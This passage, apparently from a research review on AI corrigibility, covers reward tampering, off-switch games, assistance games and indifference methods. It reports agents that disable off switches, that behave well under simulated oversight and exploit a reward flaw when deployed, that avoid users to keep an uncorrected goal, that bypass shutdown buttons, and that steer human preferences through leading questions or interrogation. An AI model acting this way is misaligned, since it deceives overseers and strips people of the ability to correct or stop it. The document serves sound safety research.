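| The reward function is uninformative | The reward function carrying information about how the world will develop | A TI-considering agent changes its function to learn from the user's reaction |
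| The reward function is state-based | Rewards for having a particular reward function later | The agent installs the function that its current one rewards it for having |

Privacy fails if other people or systems can inspect the agent's reward function and act on what they find. Suppose a supplier gives the dinner service a discount if its program rewards it for buying from that supplier. The service then has a reason to edit its program even if it judges the results by its current reward function, because the edit gets it cheaper ingredients.

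If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it, in the sense that any policy optimal under the later function must also be optimal under the current one. For example, the agent would have no incentive to prevent an update that doubled every reward.

A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. This holds even if later reward functions would be informative, because the agent plans as if it would never see them and so can't expect to learn anything from them.

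Everitt and colleagues admit that the assumptions often won't hold completely, but argue that stating them is still useful because designers can then judge how badly a given system violates them. Privacy is the hardest of these assumptions to defend when many people can observe the system. Any direct effect of the reward function on the world breaks the privacy assumption, even if the program's source code stays hidden.

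### Which learning algorithms foresee interference

An agent can turn out TI-considering or TI-ignoring without anyone designing it that way, because learning algorithms differ in what they take into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a closely related case, in which the action an agent chooses can be replaced by another, for example because a supervisor steps in, a safety constraint applies or the agent is damaged.

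They compared four algorithms. Q-learning, which Armstrong and colleagues used on the career grid, values an action on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa instead uses the next action under the agent's current policy, and it has two versions for cases where something may replace that action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy chose, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one carried out. Evolution strategies try variations on whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

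In one test, an agent on a grid could disable its off switch before a supervisor could stop it. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

In the third test, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In the simulation, completing the task earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1. The corresponding rewards for the real task were 2 and 3. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

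| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Simulation or real task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets stopped |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in the real task |

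In the third test, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa acted as if nothing would ever replace their actions, even after being stopped throughout training. Empirical Sarsa took future interference into account, but not interference with its current action. Evolution strategies took both into account, so they found a policy that deceives the supervisor.

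Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here even though they earned less, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are easy to see. But the blindness that keeps these agents from disabling the off switch also leads them to drink the whisky. Similarly, TI-ignoring agents accept correction but don't guard against accidents.

An earlier hypothesis was that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about the best possible policy (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. The experiments modified the agents' actions, not the reward function, so they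 don't test this directly.

Q-learning sometimes takes changes to the reward function into account. It did so on the career grid because the agent's state included its belief about its reward function, and Q-learning learns the consequences of changes in state. A Q-learning agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would also learn to tamper if it could see both numbers and trained on the reward it received.

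Langlois and Everitt make a similar point about the whisky. If the designers had treated drunkenness as part of how the world changes, Q-learning would have learned to avoid it. Whether an algorithm ignores a change therefore depends on both the algorithm and how the designers describe the change to it.

### Influence as a means and influence as a result

Carroll and colleagues define incentives differently. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all its optimal policies change how the person's reward function evolves, compared with the inaction policy. The agent need not gain anything from the change.

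This definition includes side effects, which *Agent Incentives* explicitly leaves out. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent rewarded only for acting unpredictably. Its best policy is to choose every action at random. If some of those actions affect a person's preferences, the agent will change those preferences, even though doing so doesn't help it to be unpredictable.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a more realistic example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to do so. Once he was a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. Suppose the assistant judges everything by Derek's original reward function, which is one of several objectives the paper considers. It will then encourage him to write. Every optimal policy changes what he wants, so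 there is an incentive for influence by the paper's definition. But the assistant's goal is for Derek to be a poet, and it would score just as well if he could become one and keep loving it.

This assumes that Derek's later feelings don't affect whether he writes. If he would stop once he came to dislike it, the assistant would also have a reason to control his feelings, to keep him writing.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case of this kind based on the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. A robot makes soup with a human, who can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups on plates. Doing either job makes the human like it more. At the start, the human enjoys only delivering plates, and the robot judges everything by that original preference. Putting even one onion in a pot would make the human more interested in onions and leave them spending less time on plates. The robot therefore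 stops the human from adding an onion, even when it would have raised the team's score.

The robot has the same reason as the TI-considering agent that avoids its user, which is that a later reward function would lead to actions that score badly under the original one. The only difference is that the human, not the agent, would take those actions. Current-RF optimisation is harder to apply to people because they act on what they want, so their reward functions can't be private. A program's can be, at least approximately. Judging plans by someone's present preferences may therefore still give an agent a reason to control their future ones.

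The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose we apply the inaction test to the implemented reward function in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. An agent that did nothing would never reach the user, so its reward function would never change. The TI-considering agent avoids the user, so its reward function never changes either. By this test it exerts no influence, even though it deliberately keeps the wrong function. The TI-ignoring agent does exert influence, because it passes the user and gets corrected.

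| Case | Is affecting the reward function an instrumental goal? | Is there an incentive for influence, relative to inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent flips the diamond number | Yes | Yes |
| TI-considering agent avoids the user | Yes, to preserve the function | No |
| TI-ignoring agent passes the user on its way to the rocks | No | Yes |
| Assistant encourages Derek, whose feelings don't affect his writing | No | Yes |
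| Robot keeps the human away from the onions | Yes | Yes, if the human would otherwise have used them |

The result for the TI-considering agent depends on the baseline. If the user walked up to the agent and corrected it at a fixed time, an agent that did nothing would be corrected, and running away would count as influence. Designers who use the inaction test therefore need to check that the agent would receive the corrections they want if it did nothing.

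Instrumental goals are more useful for predicting how an agent will respond to obstacles. If the designers put a wall around the diamond number, the standard agent will look for another way to reach it, because it gains from the change. An agent that flips the number only because the square lies on its route has no reason to look for another way. The inaction test is more useful for finding out what happens to people. Derek ends up unhappy whether or not his unhappiness was an instrumental goal of his assistant, and removing every path through his preferences from the assistant's objective wouldn't help him.

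Both definitions require something to be true of every optimal policy, so neither covers an indifferent agent. For example, the TI-ignoring child values asking its mother and asking its father equally. It has no incentive to keep the wrong goal under either definition, but it may still ask its mother and keep that goal.

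## Does treating the reward as a fixed hidden fact remove the incentive to steer?

If an agent's reward depends on a fixed fact about what a person wants, the person's answers and corrections are only evidence about that fact. Distorting the evidence doesn't change the reward, so an agent that understands its situation has no incentive to elicit a misleading answer. This argument works if the agent's model of people is right. Most objections concern cases where the model is wrong or the agent has nothing left to learn.

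### Why the agent wants better evidence

The best-known form of this idea is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. The machine tries to maximise a reward that it never sees, so it gains nothing from a flattering but false answer.

Everitt and colleagues express this as a claim about incentives. Data from the user can affect a direct learning agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions. For example, Alice's answer to a question can improve her dinner only by helping the dinner service order a better one. The agent's only instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent that trusts the user's correction goes to the user as soon as it can. It doesn't learn from a source it knows to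 be untrustworthy.

The claim depends on three assumptions like those for current-RF optimisation, but about the data instead of the agent's reward function. The data must be private, the reward must not depend on them, and they must carry no information about how the world will develop. If a supplier gave discounts to services whose customers praised its curry, the data would not be private, and the dinner service would gain from Alice's praise whether or not she meant it.

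Even when all three hold, the agent may use harmful means to get information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose the dinner service could interrogate Alice on the first evening and learn for certain whether she likes spicy food. It would order curry for 10 points a night if she does and pasta for 7 if she doesn't, so it could expect 59.5 points over the week. Ordering one curry as an experiment and then choosing by what she leaves on her plate gives 51.6, which is 7.9 points less than interrogating her.

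One reply is that Alice's true reward function covers how the service treats her as well as what she eats. If she hates being interrogated, a service that takes this into account will usually leave her alone. But it can take this into account only if its designers included reward functions that penalize interrogation among those the service considers possible. If all of those functions score only meals, waking her at three in the morning to question her does not lower the reward under any of them.

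### A robot that can disable its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a basic form of correction, turning a machine off. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off; or defer, announcing the action and letting a human decide whether to press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth to her. The robot's goal is to maximise that value, but it doesn't know what the value is.

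Suppose the robot's action is worth +4 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected value of ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it was worth +4 and switch the robot off if it was worth −6. Deferring to her is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so the robot should leave its off switch alone.

With a rational human, the robot never loses by deferring, whatever it believes about the action. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This follows from the general argument for the value of information, which is that a free and reliable answer can't make a decision worse.

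The robot gains from deferring only if the human's decision is related to the action's value. If she allowed the action with a fixed probability q, whatever its value, deferring would be worth −q, which is never better than switching off. A robot that treats the switch as a random event therefore has no reason to preserve it.

The human may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

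½ × (1 − e) × 4 + ½ × e × (−6) = 2 − 5e

For deferring to be better than switching off, e must be below 0.4. If she errs half the time, deferring is worth −0.5, so the robot should switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the human is more likely to make a mistake when little depends on her decision. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

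Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value increases. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections that respond to the action's value, and this benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random.

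In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's only evidence about the action is the human's decision. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates her utilities with a machine-learning model. The robot still never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

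### Why the gain disappears as the agent learns

The robot gains less from deferring as it becomes more certain. The table uses the same two possible values, +4 and −6, but varies the probability that the action is good. The last column gives the error rate at which the robot stops gaining by deferring.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a faultless human | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain is zero |
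|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 0 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure will disable its switch if it thinks the human is wrong 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure will defer only to a human who is never wrong. Refusing to defer isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

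An agent that has learned all it can from a person has no further reason to defer to her and may stop, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is good, and it has already learned that the human would allow it. Acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring is also worth 1, because the robot would learn nothing new from her decision.

Arguably, by then the agent knows what she wants as well as her behaviour can show it, so her corrections would add little to that knowledge. But she may know facts about the world that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew her reward function perfectly could choose an action that she knew to be disastrous. The agent would still have reason to defer to her on questions of fact, although less and less as it came to know more than she does.

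The reply works only if the agent has learned the right things. People want an off switch mainly for cases where it hasn't, and an agent that is confident but wrong will see no more reason to defer than if it were right.

Designers could try to keep the agent permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy observation of a customer's preference and can be made to overestimate the noise. Overestimating it gave the robot more reason to defer but, beyond a certain point, made it produce less value for the customer. The robot did best when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

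The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot could learn about the action in some other way, it might disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the agent misreads people

The designers have to supply the model of how Alice chooses her answers, and they usually assume that she is roughly rational. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't cover data that the agent has tampered with. If the agent pressures Alice, she may not answer as a roughly rational person would.

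A wrong model doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to steer. If the agent uses the same model to predict Alice's answers and to interpret them, it can't expect any question to shift its belief in a particular direction. It may still ask a leading question by accident, take the answer at face value and become confident of something false.

The incentive can return if designers use one model to predict answers and another to infer the reward from them. Suppose the dinner service starts with even odds that Alice likes spicy food and treats her answer as 90% reliable. After a "yes", it orders curry, which it values at 9.2 points. After a "no", it orders pasta, which is worth 7. If it gives "yes" a 50% chance, asking makes tonight's dinner worth 8.1 points on average.

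Now suppose a separate model, trained on past conversations, predicts that a leading question will get a "yes" 80% of the time. The service still treats that "yes" as 90% reliable, so it values the leading question at 0.8 × 9.2 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.76. The service will therefore prefer the leading question to the honest one, even though the extra 0.66 points are imaginary, because the question doesn't make Alice like spicy food any more.

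The agent can check whether its model predicts what people do, but accurate predictions don't show that the model interprets their behaviour correctly. A model in which Alice likes curry and says so predicts the same answers as one in which she dislikes curry and always says the opposite. In 2017, Milli and others proposed a partial check in which the agent carries out a person's orders for a fixed number of steps, then tests how accurately its model predicts those orders. This can detect a model that predicts the orders badly, but not one that predicts them well while misinterpreting what the person wants.

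### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the reward model can make an agent ignore correction. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system wrongly values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and learning θ perfectly would not correct the error.

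In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50 points. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, because no action is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the system.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can use after the system has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. The faulty system ignores the order because it values carrying on at 2 or more and shutting down at 0. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does anything else. This raises the expected value to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can bypass the button, it does, and the expected value is negative again.

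This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. Milli and others proved that a system does no harm on average by departing from a person's orders if it has the correct beliefs about her reward function. The faulty system has incorrect beliefs, and more evidence doesn't correct them because the system assigns no probability to the sign being wrong.

Designers could respond by making the system uncertain about the sign. Suppose a system with the wrong sign gave a 10% probability to the correct one. Carey assumes a human who picks an action at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise recommends the best one. The safe action is best only if the risky one is worth −50, which the system initially considers 5% likely. After the human recommends the safe action, Bayesian updating raises that probability to at least 91%, and the system obeys. This calculation is not in Carey's paper, but it shows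 that a small initial doubt about the sign can be enough to make the system follow the human's recommendation.

Carey's broader objection still holds, because designers can only include the errors they have thought of. A system would need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. The approximations designers use instead can contain their own mistakes. Carey therefore argues for studying systems that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, for example, that one small, verified module works correctly. The avoidable-button example shows that such a module isn't enough if the rest of the system has an incentive to bypass it.

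### Building houses without seeing the plan

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building task in the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

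PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. It had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on its guesses from the same noisy reward. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

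Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a program that imitated human players, using houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. Working alone, the program completed 71% of the house with about 200 building actions. The best PPO assistant contributed 7% of the house. AssistanceZero contributed 27%, which raised the completed share to 80% and reduced the program's actions to 158.

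The choice of program to stand in for the human mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, some of which used recordings of five people playing 18 games. Programs that maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people did. Programs that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best, which suggests that the usual assumption that people behave roughly rationally can be inaccurate.

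In a user study, the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls of a house too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

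The theory predicts this behaviour, since the player's correction is evidence about the plan. But the study didn't test whether the assistant would manipulate a player or resist being switched off. During training, the reward came from the true plan, so the assistant had nothing to gain by misleading anyone about how well it had done, but designers don't have a true plan to consult for most things people want.

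A small change to the reward can also bring back a bad incentive. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

They also suggest how to train chatbots in this way. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated person wouldn't help if the judge could see that the task was unfinished. But an assistant that could fool the judge would still have a reason to, because the judge's score is an implemented reward, not the hidden fact itself.

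### When a literal robot leaves the human no way to object

An agent can be impossible to correct even when its list of possible goals is right, because of how it interprets actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked two, and each will add one more, starting with the human. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

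Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the human wants the first shape. It interprets her actions as if she were working alone, which is the usual approach in inverse reinforcement learning. If she places a block at the side, that was the only good move for the first shape but one of two equally good moves for the second. Bayesian updating raises the probability of the first shape to

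(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it places its block on top. If the human had placed hers on top, the robot would have placed its own at the side. Either way they build the second shape. The human can't get the first shape whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third, however rational the robot thinks she is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that also considers how the human expects it to respond. If she wanted the second shape, she would do better to place her block on top, because the robot would then be certain of her goal. A block at the side therefore indicates the first shape. If the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational, one such move makes it certain that she wants the first shape, even if it previously thought that very unlikely.

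They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own distinguishing actions and the human loses nothing by choosing them. A computer can then find the solution about as easily as if the robot already knew the goal. The published test used calculations for the two shapes, not human participants. "Corrigible" here means that the human can convey any goal, no matter what the robot initially believes. It does not mean that the human can switch the robot off.

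The method depends on the human using the same convention. Someone who wanted the second shape might place a block at the side, without realising that the robot would read this as a signal for the first. The robot would then add another block at the side, and their joint score would be 0. The literal robot in the example would have placed its block on top and scored 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but this is not necessarily true for people who haven't yet learned how it responds.

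### Learning from someone who is still learning

Assistance games usually assume that people know what they want, but Alice may order curry several times before she realises that she prefers pasta. An agent that treats her early orders as expert choices will wrongly conclude that she prefers curry. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which choices are best. In their model, the person's true reward function is fixed, and the observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

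They first consider a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can learn which option is best by assuming it is the one the person chose last. Over time, this rule does almost as well as the person.

But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much better one option is than another. If Alice quickly settles on pasta, her orders don't reveal whether curry is slightly less enjoyable or makes her ill. However long the observer watches, its total error may keep growing in proportion to the number of choices.

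This is a problem for deference because an agent needs those sizes to decide when to accept correction. In the off-switch game with a human who errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5 if the bad outcome is worth −6, which is better than acting at once or switching off. If the bad outcome is worth only −1, acting at once is worth 1.5 and deferring 1.25, so the robot acts. The good outcome ranks above the bad one in both cases, so the robot can't decide whether to defer from the ranking alone.

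An observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes in a regular way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time but who still occasionally chooses worse options, and chooses them less often the worse they are. They prove that an observer with a model of how the person's errors depend on value can estimate the rewards themselves from how often the person makes each choice. Similar guarantees for some other measures of accuracy remain conjectures.

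### Preferences that change on a fixed schedule

A person's preferences may also change after she learns what they are. In each round of the game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds without seeing that preference. Unlike in the standard assistance game, the assistant can observe their shared reward.

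The paper measures success by regret, which is how far the pair's reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Efficient algorithms can't guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false.

The regret of the paper's algorithms grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds without prior coordination, and roughly as √T if the human and assistant agree in advance on a code for signalling changes of policy. In both cases, their average shortfall against the benchmark shrinks towards zero as they continue to play.

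These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. This allows the human's tastes to drift every day, but it rules out any influence from the assistant's actions.

The paper also proves that no such guarantee is possible if preferences can respond to play in any way at all. In one of its games, the human has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the pair earn a point whenever the assistant names the right preference. In each round, the human and assistant choose their policies independently, given what has happened so far. After each signal, the assistant can name at most one preference more than half the time. Since there are only two signals, the pair will always get at least one of the three preferences right no more than half the time.

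An adversary that knows how the pair choose their policies can select that preference every round, so over 600 rounds they can expect at most 300 points. One of the three preferences must come up in no more than a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would earn at least 400. The shortfall of at least 100 points grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and no learning algorithm can prevent this.

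Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants, so the result doesn't mean that an assistant can never help someone whose preferences respond to its actions. A useful guarantee would need assumptions about how those preferences respond. It would also need a different benchmark, because regret compares policies on the same sequence of preferences. If a week of salads would have changed what Alice wanted for dinner, scoring the salad policy on the preferences she developed while eating curry doesn't show how well it would have served her.

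## Can counterfactuals or compensation make a learning process safe?

An assistance game needs a model that links what people do to what they want, and it can fail badly if that model is wrong. Another approach keeps whatever learning process the designers already have, such as ratings or a parent's advice, but changes how it enters the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing it.

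### The reward that would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the agent has to maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change that function. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write an easy function and put it in. If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the process is again uninfluenceable. The agent can still write its own note, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

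The same construction works for any learning process ρ. The designers choose a default policy π₀, and the agent's reward function becomes the one that ρ would have produced if the agent had followed π₀. In an environment μ, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | η₀, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The first factor is the probability that the default policy leads to the history h, and the second is the probability that ρ then produces R. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in either factor, so η₀ is the kind of rule an uninfluenceable process needs.

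The child who is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" loses a point by asking its mother. Under the original process, it asks her anyway and scores 9. If the default policy is to ask the mother, the child gets the banker reward function whichever parent it actually asks, so it asks its father and scores 10. If the default is to ask the father, it gets the doctor reward function, again asks its father, and scores 1. The child no longer loses a point, but the designers' choice of default determines its career. The comparison agent on the career grid worked this way, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother.

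The construction also stops the chess agent from losing on purpose. If the default is not to swap the reward functions, an agent playing White is rewarded for a White win whether or not it swaps them.

### What the agent has to know

Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a twin causal diagram, which has two copies of most variables. One copy describes what actually happens, and the other describes what would have happened under the default policy. The rewards depend on the states in the actual copy and the reward functions in the counterfactual copy.

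In this diagram, a real update to the reward function can affect the rewards only through the agent's later actions. Under the same three assumptions as for current-RF optimisation, the agent's only instrumental goal for the real function is therefore to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. As with direct learning, the agent might still interrogate the user.

The agent never observes the counterfactual copy, so it has to predict what happens there. To do this, it must know how the user updates the reward function in response to events, and the user must respond the same way in both copies. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose the agent has learned from exploring that the user's update makes diamonds valuable, and the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent can work out that the default policy would have led to a reward function that values diamonds,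 and it optimises that function.

Everitt and colleagues see an advantage over direct learning here, because the agent can learn from experience how updates happen, whereas direct learning requires designers to specify how a person's answers relate to her true preferences. But their pseudo-code for the method takes as inputs a prior over intended reward functions and a model of how updates depend on them, so designers may still have to make some assumptions of this kind.

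The method can also require a lot of computation. To evaluate a plan, the pseudo-code samples a possible future, infers an intended reward function from it, simulates a second course of events under the default policy, and scores the first with the reward functions from the second. It should ideally average many such runs for every plan. Predicting the second course of events also gets harder as it diverges from the first. After a year of varied dinners, the dinner service would have to guess what Alice would now be asking for if it had served her the default menu all year.

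### A wristband that no longer counts

A default policy can be bad at the task and still be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives over-18 wristbands to customers at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point for asking for ID. A human checks its wristband decision 1% of the time, and the robot loses a point if the decision was wrong.

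Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times out of three. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected score is about 0.50 points per customer. It gives them to everybody instead, because it can then sell more drinks, which raises the expected score to 0.99.

In the counterfactual version, the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Always checking would be worth −1 point per customer, but it would reveal every customer's age. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

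The drawback is that real wristbands no longer control the robot. Suppose a manager takes a wristband away from an adult who has had too much to drink. He would have received one if his ID had been checked, so the robot keeps serving him. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is not useful where people need actual control over the agent.

This is a serious limitation because people often correct a system in response to what it has done. A default policy that does very little would prompt few corrections, so the agent would have little to learn from. A default policy that asked many questions would produce more feedback but also influence people more.

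### Cancelling the average change

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method, which adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action. The correction for taking action a after history h is

T(h, a) = e(h) − Σₒ P(o | h, a, ξ) · e(h, a, o)

where e is the expected reward function if the agent follows a default policy from then on. The correction is itself a reward function. It is the expected function before the action, including any earlier corrections, minus the average of the expected functions that the action could lead to. Adding it brings that average back to where it started, which makes the process unriggable.

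In their example, the agent chooses between actions a and a′, and then sees o or o′ with equal probability. Action a always leads to the reward function R. Action a′ leads to R after o and to R′ after o′. If the default action is a, the expected reward function at the start is R. Taking a′ would change it to ½R + ½R′, so the correction for a′ is R − (½R + ½R′) = ½R − ½R′.

| Action | Observation | Original function | Corrected function |
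|---|---|---|---|
| a | o or o′ | R | R |
| a′ | o | R | 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ |
| a′ | o′ | R′ | 1/2 R + 1/2 R′ |

The two corrected functions for a′ average to R, as required. But the first gives R′ a negative weight, so the agent gains by making things worse according to R′.

As an example of the harm, suppose R scores how tasty a dinner is and R′ scores how healthy it is. Action a is to order without asking, and a′ is to ask Alice which matters more. If she says "tasty", a dish with 8 points for taste and 6 for health scores 12 − 3 = 9 under the corrected function. A dish with 7 for taste and 0 for health scores 10.5. The service orders the second dish, which is both less tasty and less healthy. Alice never said she wanted unhealthy food, and no ordinary weighted average of taste and health would lead to this choice.

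A different default sometimes avoids negative weights. If the default in this example is to ask, the corrected functions are R or R′ after asking and ½R + ½R′ after not asking. But in the career example, where the mother says "banker" 80% of the time and the father 30%, every default produces a negative weight. No default's average can match both parents' averages, and correcting for the difference pushes a weight below zero for at least one possible answer.

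The method also cancels user corrections that the agent can predict. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose visiting the user is certain to replace the rock function with the diamond function, and the default is to stay away. When the agent visits, the method adds the rock function minus the diamond function to the diamond function. This gives back the rock function, so the user's update has no effect.

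The method also does not stop the chess agent from losing on purpose, because the agent's learning process is already unriggable and so every correction is zero. In larger problems, the agent would have to calculate an expected reward function for every history and action it considers.

### Compensating the agent for a change

With indifference methods, the reward function really changes, but the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gives the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against humanity. The system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent system would have no reason to do so.

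*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite its default incentives to resist. This meaning is broader than the one in the block-stacking example. Soares and colleagues looked for utility functions that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it created. They concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

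Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formula for the compensation. When the reward function changes from R to R′ after history h, the agent receives a single payment of

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

where V*(R, h) is the most it could have expected to earn from then on under R, and V(R′, h) is what it now expects to earn under R′.

In the two-year career example, a child with the banker function can ask its father, who will give it the doctor function, or its mother, who will change nothing. If it asks its father, next year's reward falls from 10 to 1, so the compensation is 9. Its total is 10 + 1 + 9 = 20, the same as if it asks its mother. If a child changed from the doctor function to the banker function, the compensation would be −9, so it wouldn't gain by adopting an easier goal.

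Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. In their concert example, they reward the robot for handling wristbands correctly and then switch it to the reward for drinks. The compensation cancels any gain from extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to people who look old enough. It then serves whoever has a wristband, so this version would respect the manager's decision about the drunk customer.

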